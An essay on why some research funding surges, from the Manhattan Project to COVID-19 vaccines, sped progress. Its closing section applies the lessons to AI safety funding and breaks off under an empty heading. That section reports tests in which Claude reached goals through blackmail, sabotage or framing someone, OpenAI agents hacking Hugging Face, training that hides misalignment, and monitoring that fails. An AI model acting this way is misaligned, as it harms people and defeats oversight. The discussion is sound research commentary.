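The first COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months to get from the virus's genetic sequence to authorization in the United States, while the first malaria vaccine took 34 years to get from the laboratory to a WHO recommendation. Chinese scientists published the sequence on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine on 16 March. Moderna began its final trial on 27 July, as did Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. In the trials, each vaccine prevented about 95% of COVID-19 cases.

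A new vaccine takes ten years on average and costs over $800 million, according to *Towards the rapid and systematic assessment of vaccine technologies*. BioCentury reports that nobody had taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years. But the 2020 funding surge accounts for only some of the years saved, because scientists had done much of the work before the pandemic.

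### What scientists already had

The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines deliver messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein. Cells follow these instructions to make the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells, and the immune system learns to attack the spike. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces these vaccines to several older lines of research.

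Early laboratory-made mRNA caused strong inflammation. In 2005, after more than a decade of work, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found a way to prevent most of this reaction by modifying the mRNA. The mRNA also breaks down easily, so Pieter Cullis and colleagues in Canada developed tiny particles of fat to protect it and carry it into cells. In 2013 the German company CureVac, with money from the US Department of Defense, began the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine against rabies.

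Scientists understood the spike partly because a 1966 vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, which infects the lungs, had failed. In 2013 researchers identified the shape that one of this virus's proteins takes before the virus fuses with a cell, and learned that this shape is a better vaccine target than the one it takes afterward. In 2016 scientists found the corresponding shape in another human coronavirus, so they could work out the shape of the new virus's spike within weeks.

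HIV vaccine research also helped, apparently a great deal, although it had not produced an HIV vaccine. Harris (2021), in *The Repeated Setbacks of HIV Vaccine Development Laid the Groundwork for SARS-CoV-2*, found that nearly 90% of the COVID-19 vaccines that reached clinical trials used technology traceable to prototypes from HIV vaccine trials. AVAC, which campaigns for HIV prevention, adds in *Can Unprecedented Success in COVID Vaccine Development Boost Prospects for an HIV* that HIV trial networks helped run the COVID-19 trials and enroll volunteers. Harris's count does not show how much later the vaccines would have come without HIV research.

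### Public spending before and during the pandemic

Lalani and colleagues estimate that the US government spent $337 million (in 2022 dollars) between 1985 and 2019 on research that led directly to the mRNA vaccines. It spent $31.6 billion on the vaccines from January 2020 to March 2022. Over 90% of this, $29.2 billion, bought doses, including a billion doses for other countries. Another $2.2 billion paid for clinical trials, and $108 million paid for manufacturing capacity and research.

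The figure for earlier spending is deliberately low, excluding $5.9 billion of less directly related NIH grants and all spending by companies and other governments. *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kiszewski, Cleary and colleagues, 2021) used a much broader definition and counted $17.2 billion of NIH funding for research on vaccine technologies between 2000 and 2019. It also found that the NIH did not sustain its funding for vaccines against particular threats such as coronaviruses. Funding for general vaccine technologies may have been steadier because researchers wanted them for many diseases.

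### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of its health and defense departments. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The program had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

The program supported six vaccine candidates of three types, in case one type failed. Two used mRNA, two used a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike protein, and two contained the protein itself. Each candidate needed promising early data, a realistic chance of starting its final trial between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could make over 100 million doses by mid-2021. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, point out that the wartime research office had also backed rival methods when speed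 mattered most.

Companies then overlapped steps that they normally take in sequence. Phase 1 trials test safety in a small group, phase 2 trials look for signs that the vaccine works, and phase 3 trials test it in thousands of people. Every company collected some human safety data before starting phase 3, but none waited for phase 1 to finish. At least half began human trials before completing certain animal studies and relied partly on data from other vaccines of the same type. One company took three weeks to review phase 2 data before moving on, a step it said would normally take six months.

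The government ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It also paid most of the companies to start large-scale manufacturing during the trials.

### Which steps saved time

Overlapping the trials and reviewing data faster directly shortened development. Money helped because late-stage trials are expensive, and companies usually want good early results before they pay for them. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* calls the program's resources "undoubtedly a key factor" in the acceleration.

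The pandemic itself also sped up the trials, because COVID-19 was so common that cases accumulated quickly. Funding can't produce that speed for a rarer disease. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants and recorded 170 cases of COVID-19 in under four months, 162 of them in the placebo group. The Thai HIV vaccine trial took about three years to record 125 infections among 16,000 people.

Early manufacturing did not bring authorization any closer, but it meant that people could get vaccinated within days of it instead of months.

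Advance orders removed the risk that a company would make a successful vaccine and find no buyer. Payments for trials and factories also reduced what a company would lose if its vaccine failed, because the government would lose that money instead. Either kind of contract saves time only if it leads a company to start work earlier than it otherwise would have.

The US government did not have to carry the risk of failure to get the first vaccine. Its contract with Pfizer paid only for delivered doses, and Pfizer built factories at its own risk and still won authorization first. But Pfizer was a huge company, and the German government gave its partner BioNTech $445 million. The US government paid over $1.7 billion for the trials of Moderna, which had never brought a product to market.

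Manufacturing was the program's weakest part. By the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the goal. BioCentury notes that Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief scientist, had promised a few hundred million by the end of 2020, about ten times the actual number. By then materials and skilled people limited production more than money did, as in the bomb project. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week, and experienced managers were hard to hire. The government gave 18 supply contracts legal priority, sped up visas for foreign technicians and agreed to lend factories 16 military staff for quality control.

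### Is it worth building a factory for a vaccine that may fail?

A company has much less to gain than society from building vaccine factories early. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, cite an estimate that raising the world's capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses of vaccine a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society but would have brought companies about $30 billion in revenue.

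In August 2020 these economists estimated each candidate's chance of success by multiplying four probabilities. For an mRNA vaccine in phase 3, they were the chances that no problem would rule out COVID-19 vaccines in general (0.9), mRNA vaccines (0.6), its subtype of mRNA vaccine (0.8), or that particular candidate (0.5):

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.216

Two mRNA vaccines share the first three risks and would often fail together, which is a reason to pay for other types as well.

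The table shows the model's best plan for the United States and a plan with half the budget. Both assume that early construction brings vaccination forward by three months.

| | Half the budget | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 18 | 27 |
| Cost per American | $85 | $170 |
| Expected benefit per American | $775 | $923 |

Under the best plan, only 21% of the capacity would be expected to make a successful vaccine, so about $134 of the $170 would pay for factories whose vaccines failed. But three months' gain is worth $923, or about $308 a month, so those factories would cost less than two weeks' gain is worth.

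The marginal return still falls steeply. The first $85 brings $775 of benefit, or about $9 per dollar, while the second $85 brings only another $148, or $1.75 per dollar. One reason is that the first few vaccine candidates add the most to the chance that at least one works. Another is that each increase in capacity saves less time than the last. If a given capacity would vaccinate the country in twelve months, doubling it saves six months, and doubling it again saves three.

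Ahuja and colleagues also compared paying for factories with paying only for successful vaccines. Suppose a factory costs $4 per dose of capacity, and one company has a 20% chance of success and another has a 5% chance. If the government pays only for successful vaccines, it must offer the first company $20 a dose above production costs and the second $80. If it can't tell them apart, it must offer both $80. For two factories that can each make 100 million doses, the expected cost is then $2 billion, compared with $800 million if the government pays for the factories. But a company that risks none of its own money has little reason to hurry or to drop a bad candidate. The economists therefore recommend covering most of the cost up front and paying the rest only if the vaccine succeeds.

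They estimate that the capacity the United States built early was worth $390 billion to the country, and that following their recommendations would have added $167 billion. These figures depend on the three-month assumption. The model also underestimated the vaccines' chances of success. By January 2021 only one heavily funded candidate had definitely failed, an Australian vaccine that caused false positives on HIV tests.

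Another assumption of the model was that people would take the vaccine as fast as factories could supply it. By the summer of 2021, the United States had more doses than people willing to take them, so further capacity would have done more good abroad. After two years of vaccination, fewer than 35% of Africans had received a dose.

### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

The best-known estimate of the deaths that vaccines prevented comes from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), by Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London. They fitted an epidemic model to each country's deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines had prevented 19.8 million deaths in 185 countries by December 2021, or 14.4 million when they used only officially reported COVID-19 deaths, which are undercounted.

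In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues published a far lower estimate, that vaccines had prevented about 2.5 million deaths worldwide by October 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They estimated that vaccination prevented one death for every 5,400 doses and that 90% of the people saved were over 60.

Ioannidis's team left out the protection that vaccinated people give to others, but this explains little of the gap between the estimates. Watson's team attributed about 15.5 million of its 19.8 million averted deaths to direct protection. The estimates differ more in how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines and what share of them would have died. Ioannidis's team used lower death rates for infected people. Watson's team assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Many would probably have become more cautious as deaths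 rose, which would make the team's estimate too high.

The lower figure is hard to reconcile with evidence from Europe. In 2024 WHO's European office estimated that vaccines had saved about 1.6 million lives in 34 countries by March 2023. If that is right, Ioannidis's central estimate would mean that vaccines saved fewer than a million lives in the rest of the world, including the United States, India and Brazil. The true number is probably at least several million, but nobody knows it precisely.

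Only the deaths prevented because vaccines came sooner count as returns on the surge. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.1 million American deaths prevented in the first year. At that average rate, a gain of three months prevented about 275,000 deaths. Dividing all the federal money for mRNA vaccines by this number gives about $116,000 per death prevented. The true cost could be several times higher if the lower global estimates are right, or much lower if the surge saved more than three months. This figure also leaves out lives saved abroad with American doses.

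### Treatments and the RECOVERY trial

Research on COVID-19 treatments grew just as suddenly, but much of it was wasted on trials too small to show whether a treatment worked. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 25% to 22%. With 100 patients in each group, we would expect 25 deaths in one and 22 in the other, a difference that chance can easily produce or hide. With 2,000 in each group, we would expect 500 and 440, which is much harder to explain by chance. In 2021, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA reviewed 2,895 groups of patients in trials of COVID-19 treatments and found that only about 5% belonged to trials that were both randomized and large enough.

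The RECOVERY trial in Britain avoided this problem by keeping its procedures simple. Hospitals across the National Health Service enrolled patients with short forms, a computer assigned treatments at random, and researchers took much of the follow-up data from existing health records. The trial began in March 2020 with a grant of about £2.1 million.

By June 2020 the RECOVERY trial had shown that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were already prescribing, did not save lives. The same month it showed that dexamethasone, a steroid costing about £5 per patient, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%, or roughly one life saved for every eight treated. Patients who did not need oxygen did not benefit.

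RECOVERY had the advantage of a single national health service, and it tested existing drugs instead of developing new ones, which would have cost far more. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* reports that BARDA, the US agency that pays for emergency medicines, supported over 130 COVID-19 partnerships. These partnerships helped produce or supply several treatments, including five antibody products. The virus soon mutated, and by early 2023 the FDA no longer authorized any of the five for use.

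In *What Drives Innovation?* (2022), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that COVID-19 attracted 7 to 20 times as many new clinical trials as its market size would predict. A disease with four times the market of another typically attracts only about twice as many. The total number of new trials for all diseases rose by 38% in 2020, with little sign that other diseases lost out. Public institutions ran 70% of the COVID-19 trials.

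This suggests that researchers can change direction much faster than the NIH's experience with targeted grants implied, at least in an emergency that affects everyone. But Agarwal and Gaule's measure counts a trial of 50 patients the same as RECOVERY. Doctors learned little from a good part of this work because nobody coordinated it.

### Repeating the model

Warp Speed's success led to proposals to reuse its methods. Economists at the University of Chicago propose spending $60 billion on vaccine factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year to maintain them, so that the world could vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of a new pandemic. They put the expected net benefit at over $400 billion. *Global health 2050* cites an estimate that there is an almost one in four chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 in the next decade. It also argues for speeding up work on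 a universal influenza vaccine, because a vaccine against a new pandemic strain could take a year or more to reach most people.

The method suits some diseases much better than others. Ahuja and colleagues distinguish building factories, whose cost is fairly predictable, from solving a hard research problem, where it is difficult to know whom to pay. A spare factory for an HIV vaccine would be useless until someone discovers how to make an effective one.

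The US government has since turned against mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 it canceled contracts worth up to $766 million with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza. That August it announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, more than Lalani and colleagues' count of all direct federal spending on the technology before 2020. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said mRNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Their protection against infection does fade quickly, but their main benefit has been preventing severe illness and death.

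The government also announced a $500 million program for vaccines made from whole killed viruses, an older method. The program would have widened the range of options if it had been added to mRNA funding, but the government canceled mRNA projects, giving up the type of vaccine that arrived first in 2020.

CIDRAP's *RNA vaccine funding cuts threaten decades of scientific progress* reports that funding cuts have affected research on RNA influenza vaccines. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues warned in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (March 2026) that increased scrutiny could also threaten NIH grants. Other funders have replaced some of the money. In December 2025 CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, agreed to pay up to $54 million toward the final trial of Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccine.

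## What separates the surges that sped progress from those that did not

The table compares the ten surges on six features. Most entries are judgments, and the last column is the least certain because nobody can observe what would have happened without the surge.

| Surge | Technical readiness | Success metric | Buyer of the result | What most of the money bought | When growth stopped | Judged acceleration |
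|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | High in physics, lower in fuel production | Clear | Military | Fuel plants | Plants kept making weapons | Probably years |
| Wartime research office | High for most projects | Clear for most projects | Military | Research contracts | Agency closed, research clusters grew | Probably years for penicillin |
| Apollo | High | Clear | NASA | Rockets and spacecraft | Ability to land on the Moon lost | A few years to over 50 |
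| War on Cancer | Low | Slow and disputed | Patients and insurers | Research grants and contracts | Budget held steady | Unknown |
| Energy research | Mixed | Conflicting goals | Households and companies | Nuclear and fossil fuel work | Budget collapsed | About five years for a few efficient products |
| HIV/AIDS | Drugs: fairly high. Vaccine: low | Drugs: clear and quick. Vaccine: clear but slow | Patients, insurers, governments | Research and trials | Funding lasted, with recent cuts | Drugs: likely, size unknown. Vaccine: none yet |
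| Human genome | High, but methods were costly | Clear | None, data were free | Sequencing, maps, new methods | Costs kept falling | Likely, size unknown |
| NIH doubling | Varied | None overall | No single buyer | Research grants | Competition for grants rose | Hard to detect |
| Malaria since 2000 | High for control, low for vaccines | Clear, but estimated from surveys | Donors and governments | Nets, drugs, spraying | Progress stalled | Large for control |
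| COVID-19 vaccines | High | Clear | Governments | Doses | US canceled many mRNA projects | At least months |

Surges with clear goals mostly have the better records. One explanation is that a surge works when people can measure whether it is working.

### The case for clear success metrics

A success metric lets a funder drop a failing route before it uses up much money. It also lets the funder compare teams. The NIH, for example, could shift money to the genome centers that produced finished sequence quickly and cheaply. The funder can also use the metric to decide when to stop. A program without one can continue for years, because its staff can always describe their latest work as progress.

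The economist Richard Nelson studied a broader version of this problem in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, where he asked why a country that could put people on the Moon could not provide safety, health and good schools to many of its citizens. According to *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* in Issues in Science and Technology, he thought a lack of strong know-how about complex social problems was an important part of the answer.

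Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz later proposed three rules, summarized in Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, for identifying problems that research is likely to solve. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. And the research should improve an existing standard technical core. Vaccines meet these conditions, but methods of teaching reading do not. *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly contrasts vaccines with masks, whose benefit depends on how people wear them, what they are made of and how close other people are.

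Only one of the three rules is about metrics, and past surges suggest that a metric alone is not enough. The efforts to develop an HIV vaccine and synthetic penicillin both had clear tests of success but failed to deliver in time. The 1955 malaria campaign had an even simpler goal of zero cases. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a target in barrels per day, which may have done harm by favoring huge plants over cheaper experiments.

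Research can also pay off without a metric for the eventual benefit. The Institute for Progress points out that much of the technology behind mRNA vaccines came from researchers who were not primarily working on coronaviruses. They could not have used progress toward a COVID-19 vaccine to guide their work.

### Final tests and progress measures

HIV vaccine researchers had a good final test of whether they had reached their goal, but they had no reliable way to tell whether they were getting closer early enough to change course easily.

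Suppose that each vaccine candidate has an independent 5% chance of working, so researchers must test 20 on average to find one that does. If each test is a four-year trial, testing them one at a time takes 80 years on average. Running five trials at once cuts this to about 18 years but is very expensive. If a six-month measurement could show whether a candidate works, testing one at a time would take ten years on average.

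Even an imperfect measure can help a great deal. Suppose 5 of every 100 candidates work, and a laboratory test passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. On average it passes 4.5 good candidates and 9.5 bad ones, so researchers need about three large trials per success instead of 20. But a measure helps only if it tracks the goal. In the Concorde trial, starting AZT before symptoms appeared raised CD4 counts but did not help people live longer than starting it later.

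Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, argues that HIV vaccine research had a high profile, a potentially lucrative market and almost $1 billion a year, but no safe way to learn by trial and error. A vaccine made from weakened live virus might cause AIDS after thirty years instead of ten, so even a safety test could take decades. HIV drugs also lacked good animal models, but doctors could improve them by treating desperately ill patients who accepted severe side effects. Vaccine volunteers have much more to lose because they are healthy.

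Yaqub then sorted 34 diseases by whether researchers could learn safely in people and whether they had a good animal model.

| | Good animal model | No good animal model |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe enough to learn in people** | 5 diseases, including influenza and tetanus | 6 diseases, including measles and mumps |
| **Too dangerous** | 13 diseases, including polio and rabies | 10 diseases, including AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria |

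The ten diseases in the last group had no vaccine or a poor one. Diphtheria, polio and yellow fever were once in that group too, but scientists developed better techniques and animal models, and vaccines followed. This suggests that funding better ways to test ideas can be more useful than funding more tests.

The classification has a weakness, because a successful vaccine makes the animal model behind it look good in retrospect. Good testing conditions also don't guarantee a vaccine, since syphilis is in one of the easier groups and still has none.

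The chemists trying to synthesize penicillin could check whether a product behaved like penicillin, but they learned little from a failed synthesis about how close they were. For most of the program, they were not even sure of the molecule's structure.

A surge can therefore fail even with a metric for its final goal, and can produce valuable results without one. A way to measure progress along the way is closer to being necessary for a fast, directed surge. The bomb project could measure its fuel output, the penicillin program its monthly yield, and the genome project the number of bases it had finished.

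Such a measure is partly a sign of readiness, because scientists have to understand a problem fairly well to know what to measure. Viral load was useful only once they knew that HIV caused AIDS. But good feedback can also create readiness. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, proposes that clear, reliable experimental results help a field build its underlying science. People learned that limes prevented scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because the remedy was easy to repeat and the effect easy to see. In education, methods that work in one school often fail in another, and researchers can't tell which details mattered.

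### When money depends on the measure

A measure can become less informative once people are paid for improving it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Scientists who discover more may tend to publish more, so a count of papers gives some information about their discoveries. But if a funder pays by the paper, a scientist can split one study into three papers and triple the count without adding any knowledge. Colleagues who don't do the same lose money, so the practice spreads.

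Australia is the best-known example. In the mid-1990s the government began distributing some research money to universities using a formula that included their publication counts. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments or individuals who had earned it. Her earlier paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, found that the country's share of papers in a major index had risen by 25% in a decade. Meanwhile, Australia's citation impact fell from sixth among 11 rich countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993.

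The evidence that quality suffered is weaker than the example's fame suggests. The fall from sixth to tenth came before the formula paid out any money. *Perverse effects of output based research funding* repeated the analysis with data from a longer period, rejected Butler's conclusion and found that the quality of Australian research had improved. Australia did publish a larger share of the world's papers, but it is far from clear that this came at the expense of quality.

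A measure of progress is safer when it is close to the real goal and outsiders can check it. In the genome project, careless work was risky because other centers rechecked it. Even a measure that nobody can cheat on may omit something important. The HIV drug stavudine, for example, lowered viral load as intended but damaged patients' nerves.

### Readiness, buyers, management and rivalry

Comparisons within one surge are more informative than comparisons between surges, because more of the circumstances are the same.

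| Did better | Did worse | What they shared | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drugs | HIV vaccine | Virus, main public funder, period | Progress measure, scientific knowledge, willingness of patients to take risks |
| Penicillin from mold | Synthetic penicillin | Drug, war, research agency | Existing industrial methods |
| Efficient appliances | Synthetic fuels | Government department, energy crisis | Small projects, willing buyers |
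| RECOVERY trial | Small COVID-19 treatment trials | Disease, year | Organization and size |

**Technical readiness** explains the most. It fits the first two pairs and the contrast between Apollo and the War on Cancer. The leaders of the wartime research office also considered it when choosing projects. They strongly supported basic research but thought it should be done before a crisis (Sampat 2023, *The history and political economy of NIH peer review*). Nelson thinks spending heavily on practice is a poor bet where understanding is weak, though he acknowledges that scientists often make this argument out of self-interest.

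Readiness does not explain the outcome of the synthetic fuels program, whose main problem was the price of oil. Readiness is also hard to judge in advance, and experts were too optimistic about both synthetic penicillin and an HIV vaccine. A funder can more easily check whether a field has a measure of progress that has predicted real results.

**A single committed buyer** also made some surges easier. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas energy technologies had to sell in a market. In *Public R&D and social challenges*, Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) argue that this makes the two programs poor models for problems such as climate change, whose solutions have to win over many private users and compete with technologies that powerful industries support. Drawing on a 2010 paper about global warming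 by Mowery, Nelson and Ben Martin, they recommend stable, long-term funding, competing approaches and wide access to results instead of a search for a single breakthrough.

A committed buyer matters most when a new technology costs more than the one it would replace. A buyer can't make up for missing science. Governments would gladly buy an effective HIV vaccine, but none exists yet. Some projects also don't need a buyer, and the Human Genome Project succeeded without one.

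**Management** probably explains much of RECOVERY's advantage over smaller trials. In *Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2022) describe the wartime research office as running many moonshots at once under central management. They think it is a more useful model than the Manhattan Project for a crisis with several urgent problems. The pandemic, for example, presented dozens of problems besides vaccine development that might have benefited from coordinated research.

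However, no single management style stands out. The wartime office concentrated radar research in one laboratory but spread the search for malaria drugs among more than 100 institutions. The Virus Cancer Program had elaborate plans but never produced its vaccine. Success can also make a gamble look like good judgment. If the third Saturn V had failed with a crew aboard, people would remember Mueller's decision to cut the test flights very differently.

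**Rivalry** sped up some programs, most clearly when Celera challenged the public genome project. Even a distant rival can have this effect. The United States raced to build an atomic bomb although Germany had no serious bomb program, and raced to the Moon although the Soviet Union had not committed to a landing as of late 1962. But competition can't make up for missing knowledge, and it may encourage hasty claims. Within six months in 1971, three teams each announced a probable human cancer virus, and none of the findings held up.

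Readiness probably mattered most, followed closely by having a way to measure progress. A committed buyer is decisive mainly for products that can't yet compete on price. Good management and rivalry can speed up work that is already feasible, but these cases show little sign that either can make up for missing science.

### Where extra money stops helping

People often ran short first, as in the NIH's early AIDS program and the COVID-19 vaccine factories. Higher pay can quickly move trained people between employers, but training more of them takes longer.

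Money also can't shorten steps that must follow one another. Suppose a project has four years of such steps and six years of other work that shrinks in proportion to the budget:

time in years = 4 + 6 / (budget relative to normal)

The project takes 10 years with a normal budget, 7 with twice the budget, 5.5 with four times and 4.6 with ten times. The first doubling saves three years, but going from four to ten times the normal budget saves less than one. No budget can bring the total below four years.

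A funder that reaches this limit has to reorganize the work. The COVID-19 vaccine makers overlapped trial phases, and NASA tested all the stages of its rocket together. Both approaches carried risks that a slower schedule would have avoided.

The third limit is the supply of good ideas. During the war, expert committees reviewed 951 medical research proposals and recommended 638, of which 593 received contracts, according to Sampat. About three in five proposals were already funded, so a much larger program would soon have needed new proposals or ones the experts had turned down.

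Returns fall faster when reviewers are better at ranking proposals. In 1946 the NIH had 21 review panels for about 800 applications a year, or 38 per panel. It now has over 250 panels for nearly 60,000 applications, or about 240 per panel. If reviewers can't reliably tell good projects from mediocre ones, the next project in line may be almost as good as those already funded. That would fit the mild 14% loss in impact per dollar among the NIH's marginal projects in 2009. It would also mean the agency could get more from its existing budget by choosing better.

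Reviewers may be especially poor judges of unusual ideas, so some of the ideas they rank lowest may be among the most valuable. *Research for health* (Cook-Deegan, 2023) compares research funding to drilling for oil. A 1960 study found that oil companies did best by combining wells in known fields, wells at the edges of those fields and long shots elsewhere. Cook-Deegan thinks NIH review handles the first two kinds of project well but supports long shots less well, including Karikó and Weissman's work on modified mRNA.

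### A small and biased sample

Wellerstein (2013) complains in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that someone calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week. His examples include calls for projects on cancer, solar power, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and protecting the island of Manhattan from rising seas. The phrase was rare during the Cold War and became more common after the Soviet Union fell. People seldom invoke the War on Cancer in the same way, which Wellerstein attributes to cancer still killing so many people.

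Remembering successes more than failures makes surges look better than they are. Suppose 30 of 100 surges succeed, and people remember 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. They would remember 27 successes and 14 failures, so surges would seem to work about two thirds of the time instead of 30%. The ten cases here include well-known disappointments, but most are famous programs, so the list probably omits small surges that achieved nothing.

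This bias also favors the argument for success metrics. A program needs a clear goal to become a famous success, because without one its record is disputed at best. Some of the apparent link between metrics and success may therefore exist only because metrics make success easier to recognize.

The ten cases are not independent, either. The wartime research office ran the early bomb program, cancer virus research helped scientists study HIV, and HIV research helped produce the COVID-19 vaccines. Gross and Sampat report that Operation Warp Speed was explicitly modeled on the Manhattan Project. With six features and only ten overlapping cases, many explanations can fit the same outcomes.

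Hindsight also affects these judgments. The War on Cancer looked like a failure in 1986 and looks much better now. Reviewers may also call a field ready only because it succeeded. A fairer test would include every surge above a certain size, even the forgotten ones, and rate each field's readiness and metrics using only documents written before the results were known.

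## What the cases suggest for scaling AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, especially as the systems become more capable. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means getting a system to do what people intend and keeping it under human control. They also test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), watch what models do in use (monitoring) and protect them from theft (security). Spending on this work has risen fast enough since 2024 to count as a funding surge.

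### Proposals and money so far

In May 2023, the economist Samuel Hammond proposed a crash program in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. For several billion dollars, the US government would build secure data centers cut off from the internet and use them to train models too expensive for companies to build profitably. Scientists would look for deception and other dangerous behavior years before such models reached the market. The government would also compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans and work together on safety. Hammond admitted that the project might itself create a dangerous superintelligence, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions.

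Later American plans have focused more on building and using AI. In November 2024, a US commission on relations with China recommended a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred an open program modeled on Apollo, with safety and security research as one of seven parts. They calculate that Apollo's share of GDP would be about $100 billion a year today. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a program to use AI in science.

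Government programs for alignment have been far smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The total includes $7.5 million from OpenAI.

The larger surge comes from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, an American funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. NIH spending on AIDS grew more slowly than this in the late 1980s. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the process took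 six weeks from the first conversation.

Most of these grants are too recent to have produced much research. In one early sign of what the money can buy, Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Redwood is now due to receive over $70 million in two years.

### Which parts of the field are ready

The forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, from about 2022, imagines a project with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its author doubted that even 40 top scientists with ample money could solve alignment within a few years, because nobody had a good enough roadmap. A commenter pointed out that in 1942 the atomic bomb's designers had mainly needed two numbers, the critical mass and the speed of enrichment. That list omits the problems with plutonium, but nobody could have written even a similarly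 rough list for alignment.

Some safety work resembles engineering. Protecting a model's files is largely computer security, and a team with more staff and computing power can write and run more evaluations. We expect money to speed up this work, much as it sped up gene sequencing.

Making sure that AI systems more capable than people have the right aims looks more like cancer research in 1971, when doctors could treat some leukemias without knowing how a normal cell becomes malignant. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. One reason for worry, explained in the essay *Returning to ARC*, is that monitoring and control will probably fail once people can't recognize malicious behavior even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that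 will happen, and many methods could fail together.

Parallel funding is less valuable when the methods share a weakness. If ten methods all depend on people recognizing bad behavior, a method with a different weakness could add much more than an eleventh of the same kind. Resolution is betting on mathematical theory, partly because a proof is a better filter for automated research than an experiment. But a proof only helps if it concerns the right property of the model, and that property is hard to specify precisely.

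### When the test improves more than the model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested what happens when developers train a model on situations like those in a safety test. The test put Claude in fictional situations where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of extra training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

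| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations in which the AI also discusses its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the small set of advice worked as well on this test as training on 85 million tokens of situations similar to those in the test. But training on the similar situations did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can hide misalignment without making it much rarer.

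CD4 counts misled AIDS researchers about whether treatments prolonged life, but the researchers could discover the mistake by counting deaths. Safety researchers can check their tests only against further tests, which may also be poor guides to what a model would do if it had real power.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Evidence is mixed on how well particular training methods carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs produced improvements that lasted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved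 AIs made little difference in more realistic tests. The two studies used different models and documents, so both results could be right.

A funder that paid for better scores on a fixed test would repeat Australia's mistake of paying universities according to how many papers they published. It would be safer to keep some tests secret from the people who train the models and pay a separate team to look for failures, as the genome centers rechecked one another's sequences.

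There may be no safe final test for AI systems more capable than people. A developer would have to give such a system a real opportunity to seize power, so the test itself could cause the harm it is meant to rule out, as could a trial of a weakened live HIV vaccine.

### More money than trained people

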